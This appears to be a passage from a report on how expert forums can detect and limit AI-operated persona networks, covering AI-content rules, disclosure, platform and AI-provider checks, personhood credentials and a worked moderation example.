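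Invitation rules hurt pseudonymous experts most. An engineer who criticises their employer's product under an invented name may be unable to get a colleague to vouch for the account without revealing who owns it. A forum can avoid much of this harm by letting anyone ask and answer questions from the first day, while making new accounts wait before they vote or approve code.

### Rules on AI writing

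Communities have put more effort into rules about AI text. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 25 of 40 social media platforms explicitly covered inappropriate AI content in their existing moderation policies. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes subreddits that ban AI art and one, r/aianimeart, that accepts only AI art.

Expert communities mainly want to protect their reviewers. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains that before language models, a polished contribution to the programming language Rust was a sign that its author had put in effort and understood the code, but that it no longer is. The project already had 1,281 proposed changes waiting. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reports about AI text were overwhelming Wikipedia editors before they adopted a stricter rule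 in March 2026. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that the old rule covered only new articles written from scratch.

The *Guidelines* of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, ban generated and AI-edited comments because the site "is for conversation between humans". LessWrong set out a more permissive policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned AI-written answers in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release.

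| Community | AI-written text | AI editing | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | None in comments; no rule yet on linked articles | None in comments | Moderators and members' flags |
| LessWrong | Only in labelled blocks | Light editing needs no label | Automatic rejection of posts that score too high on a detector |
| Stack Overflow | None in answers, under the 2022 rule | No rewording by AI | Moderators |
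| English Wikipedia | None in articles, except translations, and none in discussions | Basic copy-edits to an editor's own text | Volunteer editors |
| Rust's main code repository | Only with a label; AI-written code also needs prior agreement and tests | AI may check and suggest | Reviewers, with private reports to moderators |

Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes the ban's exceptions for translation and copy-editing, and Wiki Education notes that Wikipedia also bans AI-generated content in discussions. The ban in discussions is the most relevant to persona networks, because editors settle disputes there.

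Asking members to disclose their use of AI has worked poorly on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. Some people wrote disclosures they didn't need, while others posted low-effort AI text and said they had substantially edited it (EA Forum, 2026). In July 2026 the forum switched to automatic labels, which authors can dispute. The labels are based on the detector Pangram and range from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written".

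Automatic detectors can also give a score of zero to text that a model helped to write, if a person supplied the ideas and the voice. In the comments on LessWrong's policy, the AI researcher Neel Nanda said that he often dictated drafts, had a model edit them in his own style and then revised the result. He thought the rule would force him to label four popular posts as AI output. The moderators replied that the posts were fine, and one added that all four had scored zero on the site's detector. That was a sensible outcome for Nanda, but a contractor who worked the same way could get the same result for a persona.

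Members' own judgements are no more reliable. In July 2026, the user levkk proposed in *Ask HN* a way to mark articles as AI-generated. The moderator, dang, replied that Hacker News would probably start asking people who flag an article for their reason, with suspected AI writing as one option. In the same thread, one member called another's comment "clearly ai-written". The other member denied it, and nobody could establish who was right.

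Rust tries to prevent such arguments by forbidding its reviewers from accusing people of using AI, because "Style is not evidence". Reviewers must instead report doubts privately to the moderators, who want to hear about innocent cases too. Stack Overflow had a worse dispute in 2023. The company restricted moderators from suspending people over suspected AI answers, saying that detectors were catching genuine users, and many moderators went on strike.

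Rules on AI writing let a moderator remove a persona network's posts without proving who runs the accounts. But members with something to hide won't label their text, and members who follow the rules may give up a useful tool. Rust reduces that loss by accepting messages in any language and allowing machine translation if the writer discloses it.

### Disclosing interests and checking work

The contractor on the database forum deceives readers mainly about who is paying. Communities can address this directly by requiring members to declare any financial connection to a product they recommend. This rule also covers human writers and the vendor's real employees. In the chatbot experiment described earlier, disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive, which suggests that such information matters to readers.

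The contractor will lie. Nelson accepts that Rust's disclosure rule has the same weakness, but argues that a clear rule is still useful because moderators can identify a violation from what someone did and consider intent only when choosing a response. On the database forum, moderators who learned of an undeclared payment would not have to argue about whether the praise was sincere.

A community can also make extra accounts less useful by basing decisions on work that others can check. The maintainer of myNetwork refused the malicious code even though a second account had vouched for it. The Rust project requires tests for every AI-written change, however hard they are to write, and strongly discourages AI-written code where a mistake could break the language's safety guarantees. The database forum could ask anyone who claims a product is fast to post a benchmark that others can repeat. Agreement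 from other accounts would then add no evidence unless they had repeated the benchmark on their own machines.

This takes up experts' time, and some questions can't be settled by a test. Nelson says that much of a reviewer's work is deciding whether a change is a good idea. Small contributions are easier to check, and new contributors would be asked to keep theirs small under a draft rule for the compiler project LLVM, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*. The rule would have done little against Jia Tan, whose first patch was small and harmless.

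### What platforms can see

The company that hosts a forum can compare login records and browser details across accounts. Wikimedia's *CheckUser policy* limits this intrusion on privacy by requiring a valid reason for each check and forbidding the use of checks to threaten an opponent in a dispute. Editors may have a second account, but they may not use it to vote twice or inflate support for a position. Some wikis also let accused editors request a check on themselves, although finding no match is weak evidence of innocence.

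Large platforms can stop some accounts at registration. In the NATO centre's 2025 tests, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built software that created accounts automatically. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts at once, while TikTok and YouTube let the software register without even a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots. On average, the platforms later removed about half of the false accounts in these tests, up from 13% in 2024.

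Removing an account doesn't necessarily undo what it did. VKontakte deleted nearly all the false accounts, but 70% of the false engagement was still there after four weeks. Bluesky deleted 55% of the accounts and left all of the engagement. A forum that bans six personas should also cancel their votes, or their posts may stay highly ranked.

Platforms could also warn their volunteer moderators. In the r/ChangeMyView experiment, Reddit's filters caught most of the researchers' accounts early, but the moderators didn't know. A warning would have given them a reason to look for the rest. Schroeder and colleagues want the law to require prompt disclosure when a company flags an account for coordinated deception, with a way to correct mistakes. Being able to correct mistakes matters on a small forum, where a mistaken warning could quickly ruin a member's reputation.

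Reports to platforms can also help. TikTok removed false activity from posts that the NATO centre's researchers reported, but similar activity stayed on posts they hadn't reported. This suggests that the platform was better at acting on leads than at finding them, and moderators of expert forums are well placed to supply leads.

Outside researchers need data before anyone can say which measures work. Schroeder and colleagues propose giving approved researchers access under privacy protections. They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", where universities and other organisations would pool standardised evidence. Jaidka and Ahmed could do their analysis because Reddit let r/ChangeMyView release the experiment's comments. For small forums, the most useful release would be a set of confirmed false accounts alongside genuine ones. Such a set would be hard to anonymise, because frontier models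 can recognise many regulars from a single comment.

### What AI providers can see

AI providers can ban operators, but Musser's estimates showed that evading a ban costs little. A provider's records are more valuable because they can show whether one customer generated all six posts, which stylometry mostly can't.

A moderator could send the six posts to the provider, which would search its records and report only whether they came from the same customer. The published examples of such cooperation involve large companies, as when a tip from Meta led OpenAI to the "No Bell" operation. If providers offered these searches to volunteer moderators, they would need safeguards to stop people from using them to investigate pseudonymous critics. The searches would also miss heavily edited text and anything from a private model. If the provider kept records for only 30 days, as Anthropic does by default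 for its Fable models, the earliest records from a two-month campaign might be gone.

Even a match could mislead, because many people use language models through other companies' writing tools, and the provider may see all of a tool's users as one customer. Six engineers using the same writing assistant would then look like one operator.

Schroeder and colleagues also want AI companies to submit new models to standard tests of persuasion. These tests could measure how persuasive a model is before release, but moderators could not use them to judge a particular account.

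### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for a website to limit how many accounts each person has without learning who anyone is. A person enrols with an issuer, perhaps a government agency, using a passport or other evidence that requires appearing in person at some point. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential, then places one on their phone.

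When the person joins a forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the forum that the phone holds a valid credential but reveals nothing else about the credential or its owner. The phone also produces a pseudonym that works only on that forum. In a simple design, it would be

pseudonym = H(s, name of forum)

where s is a secret number in the credential and H is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The same credential always gives the same pseudonym on the same forum, so the forum can refuse a second registration and make a ban last. Another forum's name gives an unrelated pseudonym, so the two forums can't link the accounts, even with the issuer's help.

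Adler and colleagues favour several competing issuers because a single one would have too much power over who can speak online. But this lets each person have more accounts, up to k × m if a forum accepts k issuers and allows m accounts per credential. With three issuers and one account per credential, the contractor could run three personas alone and would need someone else's credentials for the other three. Running 3,000 personas would take 1,000 people's credentials. The scheme is therefore much better at stopping mass campaigns than the handful of accounts that can sway a small forum.

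People can also rent out their credentials. If a service doesn't limit how often someone can use a credential, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify themselves and then hand their accounts to an AI. Limits and regular re-verification make renting more expensive, but a software vendor might need only a few employees willing to lend their credentials.

Exclusion would be a serious problem for any forum that made credentials compulsory. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document, and warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Issuers needn't rely on government papers. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how people would want credential systems to work, describes BrightID and Proof of Humanity, in which people confirm one another through social connections. These two systems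 therefore share the weaknesses of vouching.

Pseudonymous experts would be better off with a credential than with a real-name rule, since the forum would never receive their names. They might still distrust the credential, because ordinary web tracking can identify people even when the credential doesn't, and a dishonest site could ask for a photograph of a passport while pretending to renew the credential. The scheme also depends on cryptography that AI can't break, so issuers would need a way to replace an algorithm that fails.

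These credentials are already being deployed outside expert forums. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises to check that each person is unique, and it opened in six American cities in May 2025. Some governments had already restricted its data collection, though a few later eased their restrictions. European Union law gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer digital identity wallets, which could hold similar credentials. None of the community rules compared above requires such a credential.

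### One moderator's case

Suppose a moderator of the database forum notices that six fairly new accounts have praised the same product. The moderator should first save the posts, profiles and posting times, because whoever runs the accounts may delete them once anyone asks questions. A public accusation at this stage would warn the operator if the accounts are fake, or smear six engineers if they are real.

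The moderator then compares explanations. The percentages below are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation.

| | One operator | Colleagues at a satisfied customer | Unconnected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at first | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that all six would join in one fortnight | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| Chance that none would answer a follow-up question | 60% | 10% | 5% |
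| The three figures multiplied | 0.0300 | 0.0120 | 0.0006 |
| Probability after the evidence | 70.4% | 28.2% | 1.4% |

The moderator leaves out AI-text detectors, since all three groups may use chatbots. One operator is now the likeliest explanation, but there is still nearly a 30% chance that the accounts are genuine. Whether that justifies action depends on the cost of a mistake. If p is the probability that the accounts are false, B the harm that acting on false accounts prevents and C the harm of acting against genuine members, the moderator should act when

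p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

| Harm of a mistake, compared with harm prevented | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% |
| Equally large | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

Holding the accounts' next posts for approval is a minor nuisance to a genuine member, so a 70% probability that the accounts are false is easily enough to justify it. A permanently banned engineer could lose a professional community and a reputation. If the moderator considers wrongly banning a genuine member nine times as bad as leaving a false account alone, 70% is too low for a ban. For now, the moderator holds the posts and privately asks the person behind each account about any connection with the vendor or the other accounts.

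The next step is to ask the site's operator for a login check on these six accounts only. Wikipedia's *Sockpuppet investigations/SPI/Guide to filing cases* puts the steps in a similar order and also requires signs that the accounts are breaking the rules. On Reddit, the moderator would have to ask the company, which might not share what it found.

Suppose the administrator finds that all six accounts use one internet address. Colleagues in an office would also share an address, so this barely helps distinguish them from a single operator. But the accounts also have identical browser details, and no two are ever active at the same time. If that pattern has a 60% chance of occurring with one operator and a 3% chance with colleagues, the probability of a single operator rises to about 98%.

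That passes the 90% threshold but would fail a 99% one. The six cases also depend on each other, because if the accounts do belong to colleagues, the moderator will have wronged all of them. So the moderator suspends the accounts instead of deleting them, cancels their votes and adds a short note to the threads for readers who may have relied on the recommendations. The moderator also tells each account holder the reason and how to appeal to a second moderator, who could lift the suspension if a trusted regular has worked with one of the six.
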